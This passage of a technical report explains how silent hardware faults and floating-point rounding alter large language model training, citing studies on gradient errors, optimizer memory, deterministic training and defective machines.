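In Xia and colleagues' experiments, too, faults in the backward pass did similarly large damage in almost every component. A further test suggests that they did much more damage than faults in the forward pass. The researchers trained a 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 and a 0.6-billion-weight version of Qwen3, injecting faults in both passes. In some runs they multiplied the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divided the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards. Without a fault, this leaves the final gradients unchanged, but the numbers are larger during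 the backward pass, so a bit flip is less likely to enlarge them. For example, flipping exponent bit 4 normally multiplies a gradient of 10⁻⁷ by 65,536. After the scaling, the same flip divides it by 65,536.

With ten wrong numbers per injection, scaling alone removed 98% of the increase in final loss for Llama and 95% for Qwen. Protecting only the queries and keys removed less than 7% in either model. Queries and keys may be the weakest point of the forward pass, but most of the damage in this test came from the backward pass. (With 100,000 wrong numbers per injection, scaling alone was not enough, and the runs produced infinite values.)

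Some faults in the backward pass do more harm than others. Tyagi and colleagues, who trained on 16 GPUs, found that errors in the weight gradients did little damage compared with errors in activations or in the signals between layers. They attribute this to momentum and to averaging across replicas. Averaging eventually dilutes the other errors too, but by then they may have spread to many more weights.

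### Averaging and clipping

Consider the gradient of 0.001 again. Suppose that 1,000 replicas all compute 0.001 for the same weight, and on one of them exponent bit 3 flips, so that it reports 0.256. The average is

(999 × 0.001 + 0.256) / 1,000 ≈ 0.00126

This average is about a quarter too high. In a real run, the replicas' gradients differ and partly cancel, so the true average may be much smaller than 0.001, which would make the relative error larger. If exponent bit 7 flips instead, the average is still about 3.4 × 10³².

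Before the optimizer uses the averaged gradients, most large training runs apply gradient clipping. If the gradient norm exceeds a limit τ, often 1, clipping multiplies every gradient by

τ / ‖g‖

Clipping leaves the error of a quarter unchanged, because a tiny change to one gradient among millions or billions has almost no effect on the norm.

A larger error may trigger clipping, which scales down all the gradients by the same factor, including the correct ones. Suppose that one averaged gradient is wrongly 1,000 and the norm of all the others together is 1. Clipping to a norm of 1 multiplies everything by about 0.001. The wrong gradient becomes about 1, and the others become a thousand times smaller than they should be. The overall size of the gradients is back to normal, but they still point almost entirely in the wrong direction. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different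 Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) gives this as the reason clipping failed to stop a training run on defective Amazon hardware from diverging.

Errors as large as 3.4 × 10³² have a different effect. Computing the norm requires squaring each gradient, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. (This would explain why the largest finite norms that Altenbernd and colleagues saw were around 10¹⁹.) When the norm is infinite, the clipping factor is τ/∞, or zero, so every finite gradient becomes zero and that step's work is lost on every replica. If the wrong gradient is itself infinite, the result is worse, because infinity times zero is NaN.

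The weights still change when all the gradients are set to zero, because the optimizer keeps running averages from earlier steps and continues roughly in its previous direction. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that this direction may be out of date, but it is unclear how much harm one such step does.

### How the optimizer remembers an error

Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of recent gradients, and v, of their squares. (AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.) Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, each step is

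m_new = β₁ · m_old + (1 − β₁) · g

v_new = β₂ · v_old + (1 − β₂) · g²

w_new = w_old − η · m_new / (√v_new + ε)

β₁ and β₂ set how slowly past values fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A typical β₁ is 0.9. Altenbernd and colleagues used a β₂ of 0.999, and Xia and colleagues used 0.95.

If the gradient has been 0.001 for a long time, m and √v are both 0.001, so the weight moves by η at each step. An averaged gradient of 0.00126 increases the next movement by about 2.5% if β₂ is 0.999, or by about 1% if it is 0.95. Adam and the averaging across replicas have together turned a 256-fold error into a very small one.

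If the same flip happens after the averaging, Adam receives the full 0.256. The next table shows how far the weight then moves at each step, relative to its normal movement, if all later gradients are correct:

| Steps after the error | β₂ = 0.999 | β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

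Adam limits the first jump because the wrong gradient appears in both m and √v. If it is much larger than the earlier gradients, it cancels out, and the weight moves by about

η · (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂)

With a β₂ of 0.999, the weight's update is 3.2η, however large the error. But v decays much more slowly than m, so after a few dozen steps m is almost back to normal while v is still far too high. The weight then hardly moves, even though its gradients are now correct. The weight takes about 3,100 steps to return to half its normal speed, or about 140 with a β₂ of 0.95.

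One slow weight among billions is unlikely to matter, but an error that affects a large part of a gradient matrix could slow many weights at once or, in the extreme case, stop them altogether. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned clipping off, a single corrupted gradient was enough to make v infinite and stall training completely. The optimizer then divided by infinity, so the gradients no longer had any effect, and v never recovered because any fraction of infinity is still infinity. With clipping on, the same faults caused repeated spikes in the loss, but training continued.

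Pei, Lausen and Karypis also found more damage with a higher β₂ on real defective hardware. They trained the same model on 12 machines that had failed Amazon's stress tests. With a β₂ of 0.95, the worst final loss was 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine. With 0.999, it was 3.08% higher, and six of the 12 machines were more than 0.5% worse. The researchers attribute this to a high β₂ making training less stable in general, since the healthy machine also had more loss spikes at 0.999. The slow recovery of v may also contribute, but their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

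### When a fault causes lasting damage

*Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (2023), Yi He's thesis at the University of Chicago, had already identified the optimizer's memory as a main cause of lasting damage. The thesis includes work that Yi He and colleagues presented the same year at ISCA, a computer-architecture conference. They simulated single-bit faults in the circuits of NVDLA, an AI chip design that NVIDIA has made public, and ran more than 2.9 million training experiments on Google's TPUs. Most of the models were for image recognition, but one was a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained to translate.

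Between 82% and 90% of the faults had no significant effect on the final accuracy. Faults in the top two exponent bits caused 32% to 44% of the bad outcomes, although only 5.5% of the chip's storage circuits held these bits. Some bad outcomes, such as NaN, were immediate. In others, accuracy fell over 10 to 100 steps and then stayed low for thousands more.

He and colleagues found that this delayed damage occurred only if the fault left a very large number in a value that carries over between steps. That value was either one of the optimizer's running averages, where the harmful numbers ranged from about 10⁸ to 10¹⁹, or a running average kept by some normalization layers, which is common in image models but not in large language models. The large number appeared within two steps of the fault, though some runs recovered anyway. In theory, the optimizer's averages always recover if they remain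 finite, but with a very high β₂ this could take millions of steps, according to an estimate in the thesis.

Gradient clipping makes the worst of these cases less likely in a modern language model. If clipping caps the gradient norm at 1, no single weight's gradient can exceed 1, so v cannot reach 10⁸ unless the error occurs after clipping. But a gradient of 1 is still a thousand times too large for a weight whose gradient should be 0.001. With a β₂ of 0.999, that weight would need almost 6,000 steps before its updates returned to half their normal size.

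Frequent or prolonged faults are more harmful because training has less time to recover between them. Altenbernd and colleagues repeated one of their most damaging backward faults at different rates for 1,000 steps. Without faults, the final loss was 4.30:

| Frequency of the fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| One step in 10 | 4.77 |
| One step in 100 | 4.33 |
| One step in 1,000 | 4.30 |

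Another test introduced a single fault starting at step 500. The final loss was again 4.30 when the fault lasted one step, but 4.35 when it lasted nine.

In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected about 100 faults, each lasting one to five steps. The final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 for the model with 60 million weights, and from 3.26 to 3.34 for one with 1.3 billion. On average, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. The faults were far more frequent than in any real training run, and the researchers chose the most harmful ones, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical defect.

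All of these comparisons use the loss, which can stay the same while the weights change. When Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted one program at a time, every run, even those with a normal loss, ended with different weights from its fault-free counterpart. They had fixed all the random choices in training, so the weights would have been identical without the injected faults.

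## Why do two runs of the same training job differ, and how much of that is faulty hardware?

Two runs of the same training job usually end with different weights even when every chip works correctly, mainly because of rounding. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and training then enlarges the difference. These rounding differences can arise at every step on healthy machines, whereas ByteDance found one silent hardware error per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A mismatch between two ordinary runs is therefore very weak evidence of a fault, and becomes strong evidence only once engineers have removed the other causes.

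### Why the order of addition matters

In exact arithmetic, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c). Mathematicians call this property associativity, and floating-point addition lacks it. In bfloat16, for example, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so 257 does not exist and rounds to 256:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Chips usually compute long sums in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the rounding errors much smaller than in bfloat16 but does not remove them.

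Sums occur throughout a training step, from matrix multiplication to the averaging of gradients. A GPU splits a long sum into parts, computes them at the same time and then combines the results. The order in which it combines them can change from run to run.

One cause is atomic addition, an operation that lets many parts of a GPU add to the same number in memory in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, reports that this problem occurs mainly in the backward pass, where several execution units add to the same gradient. Zheng and colleagues repeated one such operation, scatter-add, on identical inputs and got results that differed from their mean by up to about 0.003. The size of the effect depends on the numbers involved, and *Kernel Contracts* (2026) cites a maximum variation of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for two similar operations on NVIDIA's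 H100 GPU.

Two runs can also differ because they use different kernels. Training software often has several kernels for the same operation and picks one based on matrix size, hardware and timing measurements (Rhyner, Gao et al., *CertiSum*, 2026). The kernels add numbers in different orders, so a small change in timing can change which kernel is picked and therefore the result.

The network between the machines has a similar effect. If a network card fails or a connection slows down, the communication software may reorganize the all-reduce and so change the order in which it adds the gradients. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on five network layouts, and over 100 steps the losses differed by up to roughly 0.01.

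Using a different number of GPUs also splits the sums in different places. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on four GPUs instead of two, with everything else the same. Some of the model's next-token predictions differed before training began, and the training loss then differed too. In MXFP4, a 4-bit number format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in bfloat16. Repeating the two-GPU run gave identical results, so changing the number of GPUs caused the differences.

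Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance trained a model on 64 healthy GPUs, on 64 GPUs including one defective GPU, and on 128 healthy GPUs. Doubling the cluster size changed the loss more than the defective GPU did. Engineers who rerun a suspicious job on a smaller cluster therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether a chip is faulty.

Rounding alone may not explain the result. The largest loss differences in this test were around 1, about a hundred times those between network layouts. Zheng and colleagues note that the training software divides the model and combines operations differently at different scales, and other settings may have changed as well. This was also a single comparison, and a GPU with larger or more frequent errors could have changed the loss more.

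### Why tiny differences grow

A rounding difference in one step slightly changes the weights. The next step computes its gradients from those weights, so the gradients differ too, and the two runs can move steadily apart.

In a classic demonstration, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. The only difference was one initial weight, which they changed by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The models' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 points after three. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate.

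They then trained 100 models for each of several sources of variation and compared the finished models:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy | Images on which two models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 points | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 points | 10.6% |
| Rounding in cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural-network library | 0.22 points | 10.5% |
| All sources together | 0.26 points | 10.7% |
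| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 points | 10.6% |

Changing one bit had nearly the same effect as choosing new initial weights. The models were about equally accurate, but any two gave different answers for roughly one image in ten. A small language model showed the same pattern. Its runs disagreed on 17.7% of predictions after a one-bit change and 17.4% when everything varied.

The difference between runs grows only in networks with more than one layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, the two runs stayed almost identical throughout, and no test prediction changed. Adding one hidden layer made the runs diverge.

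The timing of a change also matters, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, showed. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, copied it, altered the copy slightly and trained both under identical conditions. Afterwards they measured the loss barrier between the two sets of weights, w and w′. This involves blending the weights in different proportions and finding where the blend's loss L most exceeds the corresponding average of the two models' losses:

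barrier = max over a of [L(a·w + (1 − a)·w′) − a·L(w) − (1 − a)·L(w′)]

where a runs from 0 to 1. A large barrier means that the two runs have settled on distinct solutions. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to cause one. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Past the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, produced any barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also found that a very small early change, of size 10⁻⁷, could lead to a substantial barrier later.

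Summers and Dinneen had reached a seemingly different conclusion about timing. They introduced random variation only after 50 of 500 identical passes through the data, and the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as when the variation was present from the start. But they left the variation on for the rest of the run, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change and kept everything else identical. The two studies also used different measures, and two models with no barrier between them can still have different weights and disagree on individual examples.

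This suggests that a single small hardware error is less likely to change the course of a run if it happens late in training than if it happens near the start. A defective chip that keeps making errors is more like the continuing variation in the 2021 experiment. Both experiments used small image models, so the 0.5% figure may not apply to a large language model. Kwok and colleagues also found that further pre-training sometimes made language models more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular task.

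In these experiments, the distance between two runs did not grow exponentially the way it would in a simple chaotic system. Measuring how far apart the weights are now and assuming a fixed growth rate therefore cannot show when a fault occurred.

### How different the finished models can be

Engineers usually measure ordinary variation by changing the seed, which alters the random choices in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for language models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Scores on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

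The seed can determine whether a run fails. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added meaningless text to the training data and compared four runs that differed only by seed. Two of them diverged. With clean data, none of the 20 seeds tested at any model size led to divergence. So if one run fails and another succeeds, that doesn't prove a hardware fault, particularly if the data or settings already make training unstable.

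Rounding alone can affect a training run as much as a new random seed. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic puzzles. The model wrote its own answers, and training rewarded only the correct ones. The researchers measured how many puzzles the model solved and how often it admitted failure on the rest.

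In one test they kept the seed and the data the same and changed only how they divided each batch into smaller parts. In exact arithmetic this would have left the gradients unchanged. A second test used 20 different seeds:

| What varied | Puzzles solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the batch (6 runs) | 33–46% | 19–85% |
| Seed (20 runs) | 34–49% | 26–90% |

As a control, Feng and colleagues repeated a run with the same division. All five repeats matched bit for bit, so chance differences between repeats cannot explain the spread.

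Reinforcement learning probably makes the problem worse because the model produces its own training text. A tiny change in a probability can lead to a different word, and the two runs then learn from different answers. Behavior that the reward does not control can then drift. The researchers tested this with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

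### Faulty chips are irregular too

Repeating a job may not show whether faulty hardware or rounding caused a difference, because a defective chip can make errors irregularly while rounding differences can repeat from run to run. On the defective ByteDance GPU that Lei and colleagues tested with nanoGPT, only one of 50 identical runs diverged. In every incident they observed, repeating a program on the faulty chip did not always reproduce the error.

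If the true rate for that GPU was 2%, an engineer who repeated the job three times would see no divergence 94% of the time. They would need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The rate is also very uncertain, because one failure in 50 is compatible with anything from about 0.05% to 11%.

A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is sound, and so are repeated small differences that it is faulty, since healthy machines produce them too. Engineers can interpret either result only if healthy machines produce exactly the same output every time.

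### How deterministic training works

Deterministic training provides this by fixing everything that could change a result. Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance does it:

| Source of difference | What engineers fix |
|---|---|
| Random choices | They record or regenerate the same random sequences |
| Choice of kernel | They turn off automatic selection |
| Atomic additions | They make the additions happen in a set order |
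| Mixture-of-experts layers | They process and combine the tokens in a set order |
| Communication between machines | They fix the all-reduce method and the number of channels |

The replay must also start from the same checkpoint and use the same data and code. It repeats exactly the random choices made in training, such as the order of the data, whereas a run with a different seed would produce a different model. Adding numbers in a fixed order makes the rounding errors the same each time, but it does not make the arithmetic more accurate.

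ByteDance uses these settings throughout training. If it used them only when investigating a problem, the replay might use different kernels from the original run and miss the conditions that triggered the fault. The drawback is that the communication software can no longer reorganize itself to suit a damaged network.

Other developers have also made training deterministic. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes deterministic computation and communication across tens of thousands of accelerators, which let engineers rerun any training step and get exactly the same loss. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels for both training and running the model. In the attention backward pass, for example, each execution unit adds its contributions to its own area of memory, and a final operation combines these areas in a fixed order.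 The paper recommends determinism for investigating hardware faults, software bugs and loss spikes.

With these controls in place, a mismatch points either to a hardware error or to some source of variation that the engineers overlooked.

A deterministic run may still give different results on another type of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, which means identical results on the same machine and software, from bitwise reproducibility across different hardware. Some chips calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on different platforms. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that applies the same rules for rounding, extremely small numbers and random number generation on NVIDIA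 GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors.

*CertiSum* uses a different method for the MXFP4 format. The order of a sum does not matter if no step needs rounding, and MXFP4 numbers have so few digits that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can usually add their products exactly. In one test, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results needed no more than the 24 significant bits available. The software checks whether ordinary arithmetic will be exact and uses slower, exact arithmetic where it cannot confirm this. In 200-step tests, an 8-billion-weight model had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

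### What determinism costs

Zheng and colleagues report that deterministic training at ByteDance changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead for deterministic training in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's widely used training library.

Some individual operations slow down far more. *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism reduces the speed of the backward pass in FlashAttention-3, a common attention program, by up to 37.9%. The GPU has to wait to add each contribution in turn. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% for the newer FlashAttention-4.

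Attention's backward pass is only part of a training step, so these figures are compatible with ByteDance's. A 37.9% drop in speed makes the operation take 61% longer. If it normally took up a tenth of the step, the whole step would take about 6% longer. That is still far more than ByteDance's 0.01%, so the company must have avoided most of the slowdown, probably by using its own deterministic kernels. A company that only turned on the standard settings should expect a larger slowdown.

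The cost rises sharply when results must also match across different hardware:

| System | Where results match | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Zheng and colleagues) | Same training set-up | Under 0.01% of step time |
| Megatron Core | Same training set-up | 2% |
| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Different GPU layouts, AMD and NVIDIA | 12–61% longer steps with larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B (Donaghy and colleagues) | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times as long |

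The OPEN-1B figure compares its 8-bit training with standard bfloat16 training. When both used bfloat16, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower on a single eight-GPU machine. Some of the slowdown may come from software that is not yet well optimized, since CertiSum achieves a similar guarantee with much less overhead, although only for MXFP4 and fewer types of hardware.

### Why a deployed model gives different answers

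People who use a language model often notice that the same question gets different answers, which is another kind of irreproducibility. This variation is usually deliberate, because the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. But answers can vary even when the software always picks the most likely word.

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab investigated why a model can give different answers to the same question. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company argues that the main cause is the number of requests a server processes together, rather than atomic additions, which a model typically doesn't use when answering a question. This batch size changes with traffic, and kernels often add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding slightly. If two words are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which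 one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

Experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) support this explanation. Repeated calculations matched exactly when the inputs, hardware, software, number format and division of work across GPUs stayed the same. Changing the batch size often altered the results, but not when the models were reading prompts of more than 4,000 tokens.

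Thinking Machines wrote kernels whose results do not depend on batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a test in which an 8-billion-weight model gave identical output 1,000 times. Rhyner and colleagues report that running this way takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as normal. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%. *Detent* (2026) notes that both SGLang and its competitor vLLM now offer a mode in which results do not depend on batch size.

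Different answers from a deployed model to the same prompt are not evidence that its training was irreproducible or that a chip is faulty. The model's weights do not change between requests, so rounding differences in one answer do not affect later users.

Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model's answers become training data. One program usually generates the answers and another calculates the weight updates, often with different kernels. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the two programs may then assign different probabilities to the same words, so training treats the answers as if they came from a slightly different model. DeepSeek uses matching kernels for training and generating answers, partly to prevent this.

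## Do undetected faults change what a model learns?

Undetected faults usually change a model's weights, but in most experiments the finished model is about as good as one trained on healthy hardware. The exceptions can be severe, and they do not always come from the machines that make the most errors.

Strong evidence shows that undetected faults change a model's weights. The evidence that they weaken its abilities depends on how often the fault occurs and how stable the training is. Whether they shift a particular disposition, such as honesty or the tendency to refuse harmful requests, appears to be untested.

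### Training on 15 defective machines

The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, a study by researchers at Harvard and Amazon. They obtained 15 machines, each with several AI accelerators, that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. Some of the machines had passed the same tests before being used for training. The researchers paired each defective machine with a healthy one and ran the same deterministic training job on both, so any difference within a pair came from the defect.

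The researchers first tested individual parts of the model. After each attention or feed-forward calculation, they compared the two machines' results and replaced the defective machine's output with the correct one, so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values in the forward pass of attention wrong, while the mildest got a few values per quadrillion wrong, and only in the backward pass. Errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

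The researchers then let errors build up within a step and compared the resulting gradients. With g as the correct gradient and g′ as the defective machine's, they calculated

‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

The largest error on any machine at any step was 5.1% of the size of the gradient. On 12 of the machines, the error never exceeded 2%. Gradients from different batches of text typically differ by more than this, so training probably tolerates errors of this size well.

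Finally, the researchers trained a model with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 design for 2,500 steps without correcting any errors. The loss on each defective machine was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but the difference between their weights grew steadily. One defective machine made no errors for the first 450 steps. Its weights matched its partner's exactly during those steps, then diverged quickly.

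The runs were short, at about 2.6 billion tokens, and the learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps. The results therefore describe early pre-training better than later stages.

### Why mild and severe defects cause similar drift

The weights drifted at a similar rate on most machines, even though some machines made millions of times more errors than others. If the drift were just the sum of the hardware errors, the weights on the worst machines would have drifted much faster.

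A simplified training step shows what else contributes. Let w be the weights on the healthy machine, w′ the weights on the defective one, g(w) the correct gradient for a given set of weights, and e the hardware error in the gradient. After one step, the difference between the two sets of weights is

w′_new − w_new = (w′ − w) − η · [g(w′) − g(w)] − η · e

The last term is the direct effect of the fault. The term in square brackets appears as soon as the weights differ, and it can make the runs diverge even without further errors, as it does after a rounding difference. The training itself then largely determines how fast the difference grows.

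The machine that made its first errors after step 450 fits this explanation. So does Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of one initial weight made models differ about as much as choosing new initial weights.

The researchers attribute the similar rates to a sharp loss surface, where a small change in the weights causes a large change in the gradients. The Adam optimizer probably contributes too, because it limits how far each weight can move in one step, and therefore how fast any two runs can separate.

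Results from Tyagi and colleagues seem to conflict with the earlier study. When they injected simulated faults into training, the weights stayed close to those of a fault-free run if faults occurred in 0.5% of steps or fewer, but moved steadily away at 1% or more. Timing may explain the difference. In their comparison of starting points, the faults began at step 2,571 or later, while most of the defective machines in the earlier study made errors from near the start, when small changes matter most. A direct test would be to switch the faults off partway through training and see whether the weights keep drifting.

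Different weights can produce different predictions even when the loss hardly changes. Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers at a time, about once per step, while training a 1-billion-weight Llama model for 814 steps. The final loss was 0.017 higher than in a fault-free run, and the weights differed by 0.7%. The two models' top predictions for the next token differed about 6% of the time.

### Does fine-tuning on a defective machine make a model worse?

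The Harvard and Amazon researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Mistral 7B, on six multiple-choice tasks, using each defective machine and a healthy one, with the same data in the same order. For comparison, they repeated the healthy run with a different seed, which changed the order of the data. They measured each model's accuracy and how often its answers differed from those of the original healthy model.

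The table leaves out two scores of zero, both from the same defective machine:

| Task | Accuracy, healthy | Accuracy, other seed | Accuracy, defective machines | Answers changed by other seed | Most answers changed by a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 89.7–90.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 34.5–38.6% | 56.8% | 42.2% |
| ScienceQA | 84.2% | 87.9% | 84.2–88.3% | 14.6% | 21.5% |
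| OpenBookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 83.4–87.1% | 18.7% | 17.4% |
| BoolQ | 90.1% | 90.3% | 89.9–90.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| RACE | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.1–88.1% | 10.0% | 7.0% |

On five tasks, the defects changed no more answers than a new seed did. The researchers conclude that this holds generally, but on ScienceQA six machines changed more answers than the new seed.

The ScienceQA exception is weak evidence that defects have a larger effect than seeds. Of the nine machines that changed any answers, six changed more than the new seed did and three changed fewer. This split is unsurprising if a defect and a new seed have similar effects, because one other seed gives only a rough idea of normal variation. All nine models were also at least slightly more accurate than the one trained on the healthy machine.

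In 28 of the 90 combinations of a defective machine and one of the six tasks, the model gave exactly the same answers as on the healthy machine. Two ended in the scores of zero. In the other 60, accuracy was higher than on the healthy machine in 32, lower in 27 and the same in one. So the defects changed many answers without making the models less accurate overall.

All ten of the changed CosmosQA models were less accurate than the healthy one, while all nine of the changed ScienceQA models were more accurate. The model trained with another seed was also less accurate on CosmosQA and more accurate on ScienceQA. This suggests that the healthy run happened to do unusually well on CosmosQA and unusually badly on ScienceQA.

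The scores of zero on CosmosQA and RACE suggest that the model no longer gave usable answers, since random guessing on these four-choice tasks would score about 25%. On CosmosQA, the loss had spiked near the end of fine-tuning, leaving little time to recover. On two other machines, the loss spiked in the middle of the same task, and those models finished with normal accuracy.

The machine responsible had not stood out in the earlier tests. It got fewer than two in a billion attention values wrong in the forward pass, and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. The models it trained on the other four tasks were normal. A low error rate in one job therefore does not guarantee that a machine is safe for another.

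### Why unstable training makes defects more harmful

Amazon's follow-up study, on 12 defective machines, looked at which training conditions make such damage more likely. Besides a high β₂, a high learning rate made it worse:

| Learning rate | Final loss, healthy machine | Worst result on a defective machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 2.675 | Loss 0.17% higher |
| 0.001 | 2.635 | Loss 0.32% higher |
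| 0.005 | 2.613 | Training diverged |

At the highest learning rate, five machines ended with a loss more than 0.5% higher than the healthy machine's, which was the researchers' threshold for significantly worse. That learning rate also gave the best result on healthy hardware, so a developer who chose settings by testing them on healthy machines would have picked the one most vulnerable to faults.

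The stage of training also mattered. The researchers took a checkpoint from a healthy machine at step 2,000, just after the learning rate had finished rising, and continued training it on the defective machines with the learning rate still at 0.005. This time the worst final loss was only 0.05% higher than on the healthy machine, so most of the danger at this learning rate had come from errors early in training.

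Hardware faults can also do harm later in training. In another test, the researchers continued from a healthy checkpoint at step 3,000, with a lower learning rate but a higher β₂. The models trained on five of the 12 machines ended significantly worse, the worst by 1.21%. Training on the healthy machine had no major loss spikes, so a run can look stable and still be sensitive to hardware errors. The researchers suggest that the high β₂ had moved the model into a sharper part of the loss surface.

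The researchers also tried wider models, whose layers process more numbers for each token. On most machines this made little difference, and the final loss was at most 0.13% higher than on healthy hardware. But the widest model produced NaNs on one machine that had shown no errors with the standard model. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not stop the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. Another machine produced errors with layers 2,048 numbers wide but not with layers half that width. Larger calculations may use faulty circuits that smaller ones leave idle, or put more load on the chip. A test job with a small model could therefore miss a defect that affects a large one.

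One possible defense is to limit each gradient separately. The researchers tested a rule that compares a gradient g with v, Adam's running average of its past squares. If g² exceeds θ · v, the rule reduces the gradient's size to

√(θ · v)

With θ set to 100, no gradient can be more than ten times its recent typical size. At the learning rate of 0.005, this limit prevented divergence and reduced the number of machines that did significantly worse from five to one. It also raised the healthy machine's loss by 0.6%, and it did not prevent the NaNs in the widest model.

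### What happened in 7,664 runs with simulated defects

Defective machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose how often one makes errors. Tyagi and colleagues therefore simulated permanent defects in the circuits of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 resulting error patterns. They then trained GPT-2, an older language model, from scratch while replaying the patterns that the hardware would not have detected.

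The study included 7,664 completed runs, using versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them faulty. The fault occurred in anywhere from 0.1% to 100% of steps.

The researchers judged each model by its perplexity, which is

e^loss

Without faults, the model's perplexity was 28.54, where lower values mean better predictions. Repeated fault-free runs varied by up to 1%, so the researchers counted a model as changed only if its perplexity differed by more than 1%, or about 0.01 in the loss.

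Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs finished with unchanged perplexity. These percentages depend on the mix of faults the researchers chose, so they are not the odds for a real training run. The researchers grouped the effects of faults into four patterns:

| Pattern | What happens during training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Occasional NaNs and loss spikes, then a return to normal | Near-normal perplexity |
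| Spike and degrade | So many NaNs that training skips many steps and the loss keeps rising | Much worse |
| Silent degradation | No NaNs, but the loss settles above its normal level | Worse |
| Gradual drift | The loss looks normal while the weights move away | Near-normal perplexity |

More frequent faults did more harm. Perplexity was indistinguishable from normal when faults occurred in up to 1% of steps, and it got worse from 5% upwards. Outcomes also varied widely at the same fault rate. When a fault occurred in every step of training in FP16, a 16-bit format, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly normal, but the 95th percentile was 192.4. Models with perplexity that high had finished training but predicted text very badly.

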